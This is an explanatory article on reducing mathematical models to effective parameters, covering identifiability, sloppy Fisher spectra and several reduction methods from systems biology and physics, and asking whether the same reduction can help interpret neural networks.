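# Reducing neural networks to effective parameters as a way of interpreting them

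## Effective parameters, identifiability and the question for neural networks

Model reduction replaces a mathematical model that has many parameters, or adjustable numbers, with one that has fewer and makes nearly the same predictions. Biologists, physicists and engineers do this routinely, because the predictions of a model with dozens of parameters often depend on only a few combinations of them. A trained neural network is also a model, and its parameters are its weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the raw numbers what such a network computes. Interpreting a network by reduction would mean finding the few combinations of weights that its outputs depend on, rewriting the network in terms of those combinations, and reading the result.

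### Models, predictions and identifiability

Here, a model is a map from parameters to predictions. It takes a list of parameter values θ and returns a list of numbers that can be compared with measurements. In a model of a drug in the bloodstream, the parameters might be the rates of absorption and clearance, and the predictions the drug's concentration at each hour after the dose. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights, and the predictions are the outputs on some list of inputs.

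Before reducing a model, someone has to choose the quantities of interest, which are the outputs, on a stated set of inputs, that the smaller model must preserve. This choice affects how far the reduction can go. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, give the example of a particle that hops at random between neighbouring sites, with a separate parameter for the probability of each hop. After one time step, the distribution of possible positions depends on all of those probabilities. After many steps, it approaches a bell curve described by its mean and width, so a model used only to predict late times needs far fewer parameters.

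Working backwards from predictions to parameters is not always possible. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free observations of the model's outputs fix its value uniquely. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, write the condition for a single parameter θᵢ as

$$y(\theta) = y(\theta') \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_i = \theta_i'$$

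where y(θ) stands for everything the observer can see. Any two settings that produce the same outputs must agree on that parameter. Where the condition fails, other parameters can compensate for a change in θᵢ, and no amount of data will recover its value. Bellman and Åström introduced the concept, according to *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori*, and used the word "structure" for the equations of a dynamic system. The answer is a yes or a no, but it holds only for a given choice of outputs. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists, among common mistakes, carrying a verdict over from a textbook example to a model with a different measurement scheme.

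A parameter is practically identifiable if finite, noisy data suffice to estimate its value precisely enough. Wieland and colleagues test this by checking whether the parameter has a finite confidence interval, which is the range of values compatible with the data at a chosen level such as 95%. More data can fix a lack of practical identifiability, but they can fix a lack of structural identifiability only if they include measurements of something new.

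### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. A weight *a* multiplies the input, and a weight *b* multiplies the result:

$$f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$$

Suppose training ended at *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, so that the network computes 6*x*. The weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 6 give the same function, as do *a* = −2 and *b* = −3 and every other pair whose product is 6. Neither weight is structurally identifiable, because even error-free observations of every input and output could determine only that *ab* = 6. The product *ab* is an identifiable combination, which means a function of the parameters that the outputs determine even when they do not determine each parameter.

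Inspection is enough for a model this small. For larger ones the standard tool is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how distinguishable the model's predictions become when the parameters move slightly in each direction. If every output carries independent Gaussian noise of size 1, the matrix has a simple form, which Transtrum and colleagues derive: it is JᵀJ, where J is the table of derivatives of each prediction with respect to each parameter. In the example the derivative with respect to *a* is *bx* = 3*x*, and the derivative with respect to *b* is *ax* = 2*x*. Take inputs whose mean squared value is 1 and average over them, which gives the information per observation:

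$$F = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the squared sensitivities to each weight alone, 9 for *a* and 4 for *b*, so changing either one alone affects the output. The off-diagonal entries measure how far the effects of the two weights overlap. Here the overlap is complete, because the determinant is 9·4 − 6·6 = 0. The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix add up to its trace, 13, and multiply to its determinant, 0, so they are 13 and 0.

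The eigenvalue 13 belongs to the direction (3, 2), in which both weights grow. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to (2, −3), in which *a* grows and *b* shrinks to compensate. Multiplying out confirms this, since 9·2 − 6·3 = 0 and 6·2 − 4·3 = 0. Such a direction, along which the predictions do not change to first order, is called a null direction. Adding one tenth of (2, −3) to the weights gives *a* = 2.2 and *b* = 2.7, whose product is 5.94. A step of the same length along (3, 2) gives 2.3 and 3.2, whose product is 7.36. The product still changes slightly in the first case because the settings that give exactly the same function lie on the curve *ab* = 6, and the null direction is only the tangent to that curve at (2, 3).

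The reduced model is *f*(*x*) = *cx*, with *c* = *ab* = 6. The number *c* is an effective parameter, that is, a parameter of the reduced model, usually a combination of several original ones. Maclaren, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Image Reparameterisation*, give the general pattern: a reduction splits the map from parameters to observable behaviour into two steps,

$$\phi(\theta) = \tilde{\phi}(\psi(\theta))$$

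where ψ compresses the original parameters into fewer numbers and φ̃ computes the behaviour from those numbers. In the two-weight network ψ(*a*, *b*) = *ab*. Their own running example has the same shape. It describes the number of successes in *n* trials, each with a small probability *p*, by a bell curve whose mean and variance both equal *np*, so that the data inform an observer about the product only.

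Maclaren and colleagues also point out that the combinations are not unique. In the example, *c*, 2*c* and *c*³ work equally well, since each determines the others. With several effective parameters there are many more choices, because any invertible mixture of them is another valid set. The mathematics determines how many parameters the behaviour needs but not which set to use, and some sets are far easier to interpret than others.

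### Stiff and sloppy directions

An eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix can be very small without being exactly zero. Suppose an instrument could also read the hidden value *ax* of the two-weight network, but with noise of standard deviation 100. Both weights would then be structurally identifiable, because a noise-free reading would determine *a*, and the product would then determine *b*. In practice, a hundred readings estimate *a*, whose true value is 2, with a standard error of 10, and reducing that error to 0.1 takes about a million readings. The Fisher matrix barely changes. Its entry of 9 becomes 9.0001, and its smaller eigenvalue rises from 0 to about 0.00003.

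Directions in parameter space are stiff if predictions change a lot along them and sloppy if predictions hardly change. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, distinguish sloppiness from structural non-identifiability because sloppiness produces small eigenvalues, while structural non-identifiability produces eigenvalues of exactly zero. They call a whole model sloppy when its eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over several orders of magnitude. In such a model, no gap in the eigenvalues separates the parameter combinations that matter from those that do not, so the person reducing the model has to pick a tolerance.

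A sloppy model can still be identifiable, though people often confuse sloppiness with unidentifiability. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) argues that a sloppy spectrum does not imply that the parameters cannot be estimated. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) notes that science has examples of all four combinations of sloppy or not with identifiable or not. Quinn and colleagues report that the standard cosmological model is sloppy, yet measurements of the cosmic microwave background are precise enough to determine all its parameters.

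Another weakness of the eigenvalues is that they depend on the choice of coordinates. If we describe the two-weight network by the logarithms of its weights, every entry of the Fisher matrix becomes 36, and the eigenvalues change from 13 and 0 to 72 and 0, so only the zero stays the same. White and colleagues observe that a suitable change of parameters can turn a set of positive eigenvalues into any other set of positive numbers, so a small eigenvalue may reflect only an awkward choice of scale.

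One way round this is to look at the predictions themselves. The model manifold is the surface formed by all the predictions a model can make as its parameters vary. For the two-weight network at the inputs 1 and −1, the predictions are the pairs (*c*, −*c*), so the manifold is a straight line and has one dimension, although the network has two weights. In larger models the manifold is often long in one direction, much narrower in the next, and narrower still in each one after that, a shape that Quinn and colleagues call a hyperribbon. Its widths do not depend on how anyone labels the parameters. White and colleagues measure these widths in units of the experimental noise and treat any parameter combination whose width is far below 1 as irrelevant. Simpler models lie at the edges of the manifold, and the manifold boundary method uses those edges to remove parameters one at a time.

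### Where the ideas came from

Much of this vocabulary comes from cell biology in the 2000s. In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (2004), Brown, Hill and colleagues modelled how a line of rat tumour cells responds to two growth factors, one that makes the cells multiply and one that makes them develop into nerve cells. The model had 28 differential equations and 48 rate parameters, most of which had not been measured precisely. The group therefore sampled parameter settings that agreed acceptably with the data instead of looking for a single best fit. They kept 704 independent settings and compared their predictions. Certain combinations of rates could change enormously without affecting the output, while the few "stiff" combinations, which did affect it, centred on the main regulatory steps of the cell's signalling network. They named this property sloppiness.

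The fit to 68 data points left each of the 48 parameters uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model still made usefully tight predictions about the effects of interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) recounts this history and examines whether the growth-factor model was a special case. The group computed the sensitivities of 17 published models on subjects from circadian rhythms to metabolism, with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. All 17 were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The group then calculated how well ideal data would constrain the parameters, assuming a hundred times as many data points as parameters and a 10% error on each point. In most of the models, many parameters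 still had uncertainties above 100%. The group advised modellers to concentrate on predictions and worry less about parameter values.

Later work qualified that advice. White and colleagues report that another group searched more than 160,000 candidate experiments on the growth-factor model and found five that, in simulation, would together determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. The parameters had been hard to determine because of which experiments people had been running. White and colleagues then tested whether the extra precision would improve predictions. They built a more detailed model with 70 parameters, used it in place of the real cell, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the five experiments. The fitted model predicted worse than it had when it was sloppy, because the results of the new experiments depended on details that the smaller model left out. The evidence comes from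 simulated cells, but it shows that a parameter can be irrelevant to one set of experiments and essential to another, which is why a reduction needs stated quantities of interest.

### The question for neural networks

Neural networks seem suited to the same treatment. Quinn and colleagues include one among the models whose Fisher eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, and some changes to a network's weights leave its function exactly the same. Unlike in biology, nobody needs to estimate the parameters, because anyone with the trained network's file can look up its weights. Identifiability is instead useful for finding out which features of the weights affect the outputs, and the "noise" in the Fisher matrix becomes a tolerance that the analyst chooses.

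Most work on understanding trained networks takes a different route, called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by finding the internal parts and algorithms that produce its behaviour. Researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components said to carry out a given behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. They commonly test a proposed circuit by disabling or altering its components and checking whether the behaviour changes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by the explanations it aims at, which must concern the network itself, describe real causal mechanisms inside it, and be open to refutation.

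The question for neural networks is whether anyone can rewrite millions or billions of weights as a set of meaningful effective parameters small enough for a person to understand. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests that explaining a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp may be intractable. *Model reduction as interpretability*, a neuroscientist's essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from a similar worry, that a description too complex for a person to interpret does not yet amount to understanding. It proposes narrowing the quantities of interest and looking for the smallest set of features that predicts a system's behaviour under one chosen condition. Its author had used this approach on models of single neurons but had not yet tried it on a language model.

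The answer also depends on whether the goal of the reduction is a count of effective parameters, a smaller model or an explanation. For the two-weight network, the reduction gives all three. There is one effective parameter, the smaller model is *cx*, and the explanation is that the network multiplies its input by six. In larger models, a reduction can give one of these without the others.

The effective parameter count is the number of parameter combinations that matter at a given tolerance. The local learning coefficient, which measures a trained network's effective dimension, gives a number of this kind. A low count is encouraging, but it does not identify which combinations matter. Listing the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix may not help either. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the eigenvectors in their 17 models tended to mix many parameters almost at random, and they doubted that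 such mixtures could guide a reduction.

A reduced model makes the required predictions with fewer parameters. Transtrum and colleagues describe a 12-parameter version of the 48-parameter growth-factor model that fits the same data and keeps the original predictions. They also complain that many automatic reduction methods produce black boxes, which reproduce the behaviour without showing how the original components combine to cause it. A network cut from a billion weights to a hundred million would take less computation to run but would be hardly easier to interpret.

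In a related distinction, Wieland and colleagues call a model good if it describes the data and makes testable predictions, and useful only if it also gives insight into the system. The 12-parameter growth-factor model is arguably useful in this sense. One of its parameters is a product of four of the original constants divided by a product of three others, and a biologist can interpret that formula because each constant belongs to a named reaction. The weights of a neural network have no such names, so even an exact and very small set of effective parameters would consist of formulas in unlabelled numbers. Someone would still have to experiment on the network to find out what each effective parameter does.

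## Finding the parameter combinations that predictions depend on

When the data leave some parameters undetermined, modellers often set them to zero or a default value. Maclaren and colleagues warn against this, because values chosen one at a time can violate a combination that the data do determine. In the two-weight network, setting both weights to 1 would make the predictions wrong, because their product has to be 6. To reduce a model safely, a modeller has to find the combinations first. Inspection is rarely enough for models with more than two or three parameters, and the available procedures differ mainly in whether they need the model's derivatives or only a large number of simulated runs.

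### Reading combinations from one table of derivatives

Maclaren and colleagues' method, Invariant Image Reparameterisation, needs a model that a computer can evaluate and differentiate, reference parameter values (usually the best fit to some data) and a choice of scale for the parameters. It returns the parameter combinations that affect the predictions and, separately, those that do not.

The method starts from the two-step factorisation φ(θ) = φ̃(ψ(θ)), in which ψ is the compressing step. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole model, which is its table of derivatives, is the product of the Jacobians of the two steps:

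$$D\phi = D\tilde{\phi}\; D\psi$$

A small change to the parameters that leaves ψ unchanged therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. If φ̃ adds no redundancy of its own, the converse also holds, so ψ is constant along every null direction of the full model. We can then find the combinations by solving an equation for ψ.

In Maclaren and colleagues' running example, a normal distribution has mean and variance both equal to *np*. Its Jacobian is

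$$D\phi = \begin{pmatrix} p & n \\ p & n \end{pmatrix}$$

and the null vector is (*n*, −*p*), since *p*·*n* − *n*·*p* = 0. Moving along it raises *n* by a small percentage and lowers *p* by the same percentage. The equation for ψ is

$$n\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial n} - p\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial p} = 0$$

and ψ = *np* solves it.

The difficulty is that the null vector changes from place to place. At *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.2 it is (100, −0.2), while at *n* = 50 and *p* = 0.4 it is (50, −0.4). A numerical calculation at one setting gives only the local vector, and solving the equation for all settings at once takes symbolic algebra, which is typically feasible only for simple models. Taking logarithms removes the difficulty here, because products become sums. With log *n* and log *p* as the parameters, the Jacobian becomes

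$$D\phi_* = np \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern of ones is the same at every setting, although the factor *np* varies. The null vector is therefore always (1, −1), and the row space, which contains all weighted sums of the Jacobian's rows, always consists of the multiples of (1, 1). The entries of these vectors are exponents of *n* and *p*. The row vector (1, 1) gives *n*¹*p*¹, the combination that the predictions depend on, and the null vector (1, −1) gives *n*/*p*, which has no effect on them.

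The steps are the same for larger models. The analyst takes logarithms, computes the Jacobian at the reference setting and applies a singular value decomposition. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the predictions respond to a change along each. The directions with a non-zero response span the Jacobian's row space, and their entries are the exponents in the parameter combinations.

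This single local calculation is valid for all parameter settings only if the model has a particular structure. After a rescaling of each parameter separately, such as taking logarithms, the predictions must depend only on fixed weighted sums of the rescaled parameters:

$$\phi_*(\theta_*) = \bar{\phi}(A\,\theta_*)$$

where θ\* stands for the rescaled parameters and the matrix *A* is the same everywhere. At the reference setting, every small change in those sums must also change the predictions. For a reduction with no redundancy left anywhere, different values of the sums must always give different predictions. On the logarithmic scale, the condition amounts to a model that depends on its parameters only through products of powers. Many mechanistic models have this form, but network weights, which can be zero or of either sign, do not obviously meet the condition.

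Maclaren and colleagues also provide a test that can rule out such a reduction. They differentiate the Jacobian once more and check whether each null direction stays null when any parameter changes slightly. If part of the null space fails, no reduction of this form can remove all the redundancy. Passing is weaker evidence. In their example, a model has the single prediction θ₁ + θ₂³. The first and second derivatives of θ₂³ are both zero at θ₂ = 0, so θ₂ passes the test there as an irrelevant parameter, although it affects the prediction at every other value.

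The test fails in a case that matters for neural networks. If the mean and variance both equal *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂, the sum is the only effective parameter, so three of the four directions are null, but only two of them pass the test. The method therefore returns *n*₁*p*₁ and *n*₂*p*₂, a correct reduction with one parameter too many. A second pass, without logarithms, finds the sum, but Maclaren and colleagues chose that scale because they knew the answer, and they acknowledge that an analyst usually would not know it. A linear network with two hidden units has the same form, *f*(*x*) = (*b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂)*x*, so the problem arises when a network adds the contributions of several units.

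The larger example was the repressilator, a synthetic circuit of three genes in which each gene's protein suppresses the next gene. The model has 18 parameters, and the observer sees only the three levels of messenger RNA, the intermediate from which the cell makes each protein. The Jacobian had rank 15, which left three null directions, and all three passed the test. Each protein has a production rate β and a threshold *K*, the concentration at which it halves the activity of the gene it suppresses. Doubling both parameters doubles the protein level along with the threshold, so the RNA levels don't change. The method recovered the three ratios *K*/β and left the other 12 parameters unchanged. Earlier work by Eisenberg and Hayashi had found the same ratios by fitting curves to pairs of parameters.

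This result depends on the chosen quantities of interest. When Maclaren and colleagues added the first protein to the observed outputs, the rank rose to 16. With all three proteins it rose to 18, and no redundancy remained. For each gene, the product β*K* affects the protein level but not the RNA.

An exact reduction does not always exist. Using the more accurate variance *np*(1 − *p*) in the first example makes *n* and *p* structurally identifiable, so there is no null direction. The singular values still separate a strong direction, close to *np*, from a weak one, close to *n*/*p*. Fixing the weak combination gives an approximate model, and the analyst has to check how well that model predicts the quantities of interest.

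### Passing the parameters through a bottleneck

Some simulators do not supply reliable derivatives, and many models' predictions depend on parameter combinations more complicated than products of powers. *Achieving Occam's Razor* (Antal, Chesebro and colleagues, 2023) describes FixFit, a method that uses a neural network to study another model and needs only simulated runs of that model.

The analyst draws a few thousand parameter settings, runs the model on each, and trains the network to predict the outputs from the parameters. One of the network's middle layers, the bottleneck, has only *k* units, so the network has to predict the outputs from *k* numbers computed from the parameters. The layers before the bottleneck act as ψ, and the layers after it act as φ̃. Antal and colleagues trained ten networks for each value of *k* and measured their errors on runs held back from training. Once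 the bottleneck is wide enough to represent every parameter combination that the outputs depend on, widening it further should not reduce the error. They therefore chose the smallest *k* whose error was not significantly above the minimum.

They first tried the method on a problem with a known answer, the orbit of one body around another. Four parameters describe it: the mass *m*₁ of the orbiting body, the mass *m*₂ of the central one, their closest distance *r*₀ and the angular velocity ω₀ at that point. The mass *m*₁ cancels out of the equations. The orbit is an ellipse, which two numbers describe completely, its eccentricity *e* (shape) and its semi-latus rectum *l* (size):

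$$e = \left|\frac{r_0^3\omega_0^2}{Gm_2} - 1\right|, \qquad l = \frac{r_0^4\omega_0^2}{Gm_2}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant. With 2,276 simulated orbits for training, the error stopped falling at *k* = 2, as it should. A search for the four original parameters from a given orbit found many equally good answers, whereas a search over the two bottleneck values found one.

Antal and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis to estimate how much of the variation in each bottleneck value comes from each original parameter. The mass *m*₁ had no influence. One bottleneck value depended on the other three parameters together, and the second depended on *r*₀ alone. The network had not reproduced *e* and *l*, each of which involves all three. The result is still reasonable, because *l* is the group *r*₀³ω₀²/*Gm*₂ multiplied by *r*₀, so that group and *r*₀ together determine both *e* and *l*.

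The second application had no known answer. The Larter-Breakspear model has 30 parameters and simulates activity across the brain from the properties of groups of neurons. Antal and colleagues fixed 19 of the parameters at default values on biological grounds and varied the other eleven. The outputs were the 3,003 correlations between pairs of 78 brain regions, and the error was lowest at *k* = 4. Three of the eleven parameters appeared to have no effect. That finding holds only for the ranges they sampled, some of which were narrow. Sodium conductance, one of the three, varied only between 6.6 and 6.8.

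They also changed one parameter, the sodium reversal potential, and fitted the bottleneck values before and after. Only two of the four values moved noticeably. Comparing these changes with the sensitivities narrowed the possible causes from eleven parameters to three, including the correct one. FixFit helped exclude explanations here, although it gave no formula for any of the four values. Both applications used simulated data without added noise, and Antal and colleagues caution that noise in real measurements can create further redundancies.

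### Finding the shape of the outputs

Diffusion maps, a technique for finding low-dimensional structure in data, use only the outputs. Each simulated run is a point in a space with one axis for every recorded output. If the parameters affect the outputs only through three combinations, these points lie on a curved three-dimensional surface, the model manifold. The technique finds the number of dimensions of that surface and gives it coordinates.

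Evangelou, Wichrowski and colleagues (2021), in *On the Parameter Combinations that Matter and on Those that do Not*, first compute a similarity for every pair of runs:

$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(p_i) - f(p_j)\rVert^2}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

where *f*(*p*ᵢ) is the list of outputs for parameter setting *p*ᵢ and ε controls how close two outputs must be to count as neighbours. After normalisation, the table gives the probabilities of a random walk that hops between runs with similar outputs. The leading eigenvectors of this table vary slowly across the surface and can serve as coordinates. Some of them repeat earlier ones in disguise. Along a line, for instance, the first might vary as cos *x* and the next as cos 2*x*, which equals 2cos²*x* − 1 and so adds nothing new. The analyst discards these repeats, and the number of eigenvectors left is the number of effective parameters.

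The main test was a model of an enzyme that attaches two phosphate groups, one after the other, to a protein. Each of the two steps has a binding rate *k*_f, a release rate *k*_r and a reaction rate *k*_cat, which makes six parameters. Yeung and colleagues had already shown by hand that, when the enzyme holds on to the protein only briefly, three combinations suffice:

$$\kappa_1 = E\,\frac{k_{f,1}\,k_{cat,1}}{k_{r,1}+k_{cat,1}}, \quad \kappa_2 = E\,\frac{k_{f,2}\,k_{cat,2}}{k_{r,2}+k_{cat,2}}, \quad \pi = \frac{k_{cat,2}}{k_{r,2}+k_{cat,2}}$$

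where *E* is the concentration of the enzyme. The fraction π is the probability that the enzyme, having attached one phosphate group, attaches the second before letting go.

Because of the sums in the denominators, a single logarithmic pass of Invariant Image Reparameterisation would leave four parameters when three are enough. It could replace *k*_r and *k*_cat in each step with their ratio, which would leave two ratios and two binding rates.

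Evangelou and colleagues varied the six rates by up to 10% around one setting, ran the model 10,000 times and recorded the final product at ten moments. Three independent eigenvectors remained. As a cross-check, they fitted the six rates to a single output curve from 1,000 different starting points. The fitted values spread over a three-dimensional region, so three combinations of the rates had no effect on the curve and the other three did, which matches the number of eigenvectors. They then showed that, over the sampled data, the learned coordinates determine the values of Yeung and colleagues' formulas, and vice versa.

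The number of effective parameters depends on which parameter settings the analyst samples. Around a setting where the enzyme does not let go quickly, the three formulas no longer suffice and the number can differ. If widely separated settings produce identical outputs, the simple similarity measure cannot tell them apart, so it has to include the parameters too. When outputs are noisy, the square root of ε must stay larger than the noise, and there may be no clear cut-off between parameter combinations that matter and those that do not.

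The method uses only distances between runs, so for large models the number of original parameters is less of an obstacle than the number of effective parameters. Evangelou and colleagues note that sampling a surface of five or more dimensions well already takes a large amount of data, and a neural network might have far more than five effective parameters.

A later comparison suggests that the learned count can be reliable on a model of moderate size. In *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability*, Evangelou, Stankovic and colleagues (2024) studied an electrical generator with 11 adjustable parameters. The eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix spanned about 11 orders of magnitude without a clear gap, and a cut-off corresponding to errors of a few percent left six combinations. Diffusion maps also gave six. To interpret the six learned coordinates, the group tried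 to predict each physical parameter from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was below 0.01 for the six parameters that the Fisher matrix had picked out and about 0.25 for the other five. Guessing the midpoint every time would also give an error of 0.25 if the true values were evenly spread.

### Choosing coordinates that a person can read

All these procedures determine a reduced space, but not which coordinates to use on it. In the phosphorylation model, dividing κ₂ by π gives *E* times the second binding rate, so a chemist could replace κ₂ with that simpler quantity without losing information.

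The singular value decomposition automatically selects perpendicular directions and ranks them by their effect on the predictions, which is convenient for computation. These directions are usually dense, meaning that each is a product of many parameters raised to different fractional powers. For the repressilator, Maclaren and colleagues therefore searched the same space for sparse products, with at most two parameters in each and exponents of 1 or −1, and found the ratios *K*/β.

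When they repeated the calculation at seven other fits to the data, the reduced space stayed the same but the singular vectors changed. Searching for the simplest products gave the same list every time, while searching for the most informative ones always found the three ratios but combined the remaining parameters differently from one fit to another. The stable, readable description therefore depended on the analysts' choice to favor simplicity in the search.

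Such a search takes much more computation as models grow. With *n* parameters there are *n*² candidates of this kind, if a product and its reciprocal count as one. That makes 324 for the repressilator and a trillion for a network with a million weights, excluding products of three or more parameters.

Learned coordinates take more work to interpret because they come without a formula. The sensitivities in FixFit show which parameters influence a bottleneck value but not how they combine. Antal and colleagues suggest symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas that fit the data, as a next step. Evangelou and colleagues tried this in the phosphorylation study and found formulas such as 0.455(*k*_f,1 − *k*_f,2), in rescaled units. These fitted well, but the researchers judged them almost as hard to interpret as the learned coordinates. The good fit is also weak evidence for the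 formulas, since most smooth functions look nearly linear when the inputs vary by only 10%. The researchers could interpret the coordinates only by comparing them with κ₁, κ₂ and π, which Yeung and colleagues had already derived from the chemistry.

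## The manifold boundary method for removing parameters one at a time

The manifold boundary approximation method simplifies a model's own equations, for instance by letting one reaction become infinitely fast. It therefore avoids two problems with other methods, that learned coordinates come without formulas and that the eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix usually mix many parameters. Transtrum and Qiu devised it in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries* (2014) for models whose manifold is long in a few directions and very thin in the rest. Every point of a thin strip lies close to its edge, so the edge, which has one dimension fewer, approximates the strip well. The edge is usually also a simpler model, because a manifold tends to end where some parameters reach zero or infinity.

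### The four steps

Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, describes a four-step cycle that removes one parameter per pass. The modeller first computes the Fisher matrix at an estimate of the parameters and finds the sloppiest direction, which is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

Transtrum and Qiu argue that stopping there and fixing that combination at its current value would not make the model conceptually simpler. The combination often involves nearly all the parameters at the starting point, and it changes from one parameter setting to the next.

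In the second step the modeller therefore follows the sloppy direction all the way to the edge of the manifold, along a geodesic, the straightest possible path on a curved surface. Suppose the parameters θ change with velocity θ̇ as the path advances. The predictions *r* then accelerate by

$$\ddot r = J\,\ddot\theta + A, \qquad A_m = \sum_{\mu,\nu} \frac{\partial^2 r_m}{\partial\theta_\mu\,\partial\theta_\nu}\,\dot\theta_\mu\dot\theta_\nu$$

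where *J* is the table of first derivatives and *A* is the acceleration that would occur even if the parameters moved at a constant speed. On a geodesic, no part of the total acceleration points along the surface, so Jᵀr̈ = 0. Since JᵀJ is the Fisher matrix *F*, rearranging gives the geodesic equation:

$$\ddot\theta = -F^{-1}J^{\mathsf T}A$$

The inverse appears because the condition on the predictions determines *F*θ̈, and the modeller has to undo the multiplication by *F* to find how the parameters should move. If the model has an exact null direction, *F* has no inverse, because the predictions cannot determine how fast to move along that direction. For example, the method could not start on the two-weight network until someone replaced *a* and *b* with their product. The same problem is common in neural networks, which often have singular Fisher matrices.

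The inverse is also why the path can reach an infinite parameter value after a finite distance. For a model with a single prediction e⁻ᵏ, the fraction of a drug left after an hour when the clearance rate is *k*, the geodesic equation becomes k̈ = k̇², and the prediction falls at a constant rate along the path. If *k* starts at 1, the prediction starts at 0.368. If the prediction falls by 0.1 per unit of path, *k* is 2.7 after 3 units, 4.8 after 3.6 units and infinite after 3.68 units, where the prediction reaches zero and the manifold ends. Transtrum's paper prints the general equation without the minus sign, which would make *k* grow ever more slowly, so the path would never reach the edge.

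Near an edge, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and separates from the others, and its eigenvector usually involves just a few parameters. The third step is to identify which of these parameters are going to zero or infinity and work out that limit in the equations by hand. Transtrum and Qiu illustrate this with a sum of four decaying exponentials, each with an amplitude and a decay rate. The sloppiest direction mixed many of the eight parameters at the start, but at the edge it involved a single decay rate, which was going to zero. In that limit the term *A*e^(−λ*t*) becomes the constant *A*, meaning that its decay is too slow for the experiment to detect. At other edges of the same manifold, a term vanishes before the first measurement or two terms merge because their rates become equal.

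Finally, the modeller fits the new model to the original model's predictions and starts again. The cycle continues until the model is simple enough, or until removing another parameter would raise the error above the tolerance.

The choice of coordinates affects the initial direction but not the location of the edges. Transtrum recommends logarithms, which put parameters with different units on a common scale. The starting estimate can be rough. Settings that fit the data about equally well make similar predictions and so lie close together on the manifold, even if their parameter values differ enormously. For each of their models, Transtrum and Qiu started from several such settings and arrived at the same reduced model.

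### Two opposite limits of the same model

Transtrum's simplest example is a model of biological adaptation, in which a response to a lasting stimulus rises and then falls back. The response *A* stimulates the production of a second substance *B*, which suppresses *A*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (1-A) - k_2AB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = k_1A(1-B)$$

*A* and *B* both start at zero. The parameter *k*₁ sets how fast *B* builds up, and *k*₂ sets how strongly it suppresses *A*. The quantities of interest are the values of *A* over time, since the observer does not measure *B*.

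In one direction, the geodesic leads to an edge where *k*₁ goes to zero and *k*₂ to infinity. Taking either limit alone would destroy the model, because *B* would either never appear or suppress *A* completely. Taken together, the limits make *B* very scarce and very potent, so that its effect *k*₂*B* stays finite. We can therefore define B̃ = *k*₂*B* and multiply the second equation by *k*₂:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (1-A) - A\tilde B, \qquad \frac{d\tilde B}{dt} = k_1k_2\,A\left(1-\frac{\tilde B}{k_2}\right) \;\to\; \tilde k A$$

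The last term in the bracket disappears as *k*₂ grows, and the only parameter left is k̃ = *k*₁*k*₂. The new model still has the negative feedback but no longer contains the absolute amount of *B*, which the measurements of *A* could hardly determine.

The approximation holds only while *B* is far below its maximum of 1. In the original model *B* eventually reaches 1, and *A* settles at 1/(1 + *k*₂), or about 0.09 if *k*₂ is 10. In the reduced model B̃ keeps growing and *A* falls towards zero. Transtrum acknowledges that the reduction is inaccurate for some parameter values because this manifold is not especially thin. In larger sloppy models the manifold is often more than a thousand times longer than it is wide, and the errors are much smaller.

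An eigenvector can be followed in two directions. The opposite one leads to an edge where *k*₁ goes to infinity, so that *B* jumps to 1 at once and stays there:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (1-A) - k_2A$$

This model also has one parameter, *k*₂. Its response rises smoothly to the correct final level, 1/(1 + *k*₂), without a peak. The model with k̃ does produce a peak, but its final level is wrong.

The two edges show that a model can have more than one valid reduction. They also suggest different explanations, since *B* is a slowly accumulating brake in one reduced model and a constant drag in the other. Transtrum reports that in larger models the choice of edge at each step makes little difference to the final result, because a limit skipped in one cycle tends to appear in a later one. He bases this on the models he has reduced, and offers a geometric argument but no proof.

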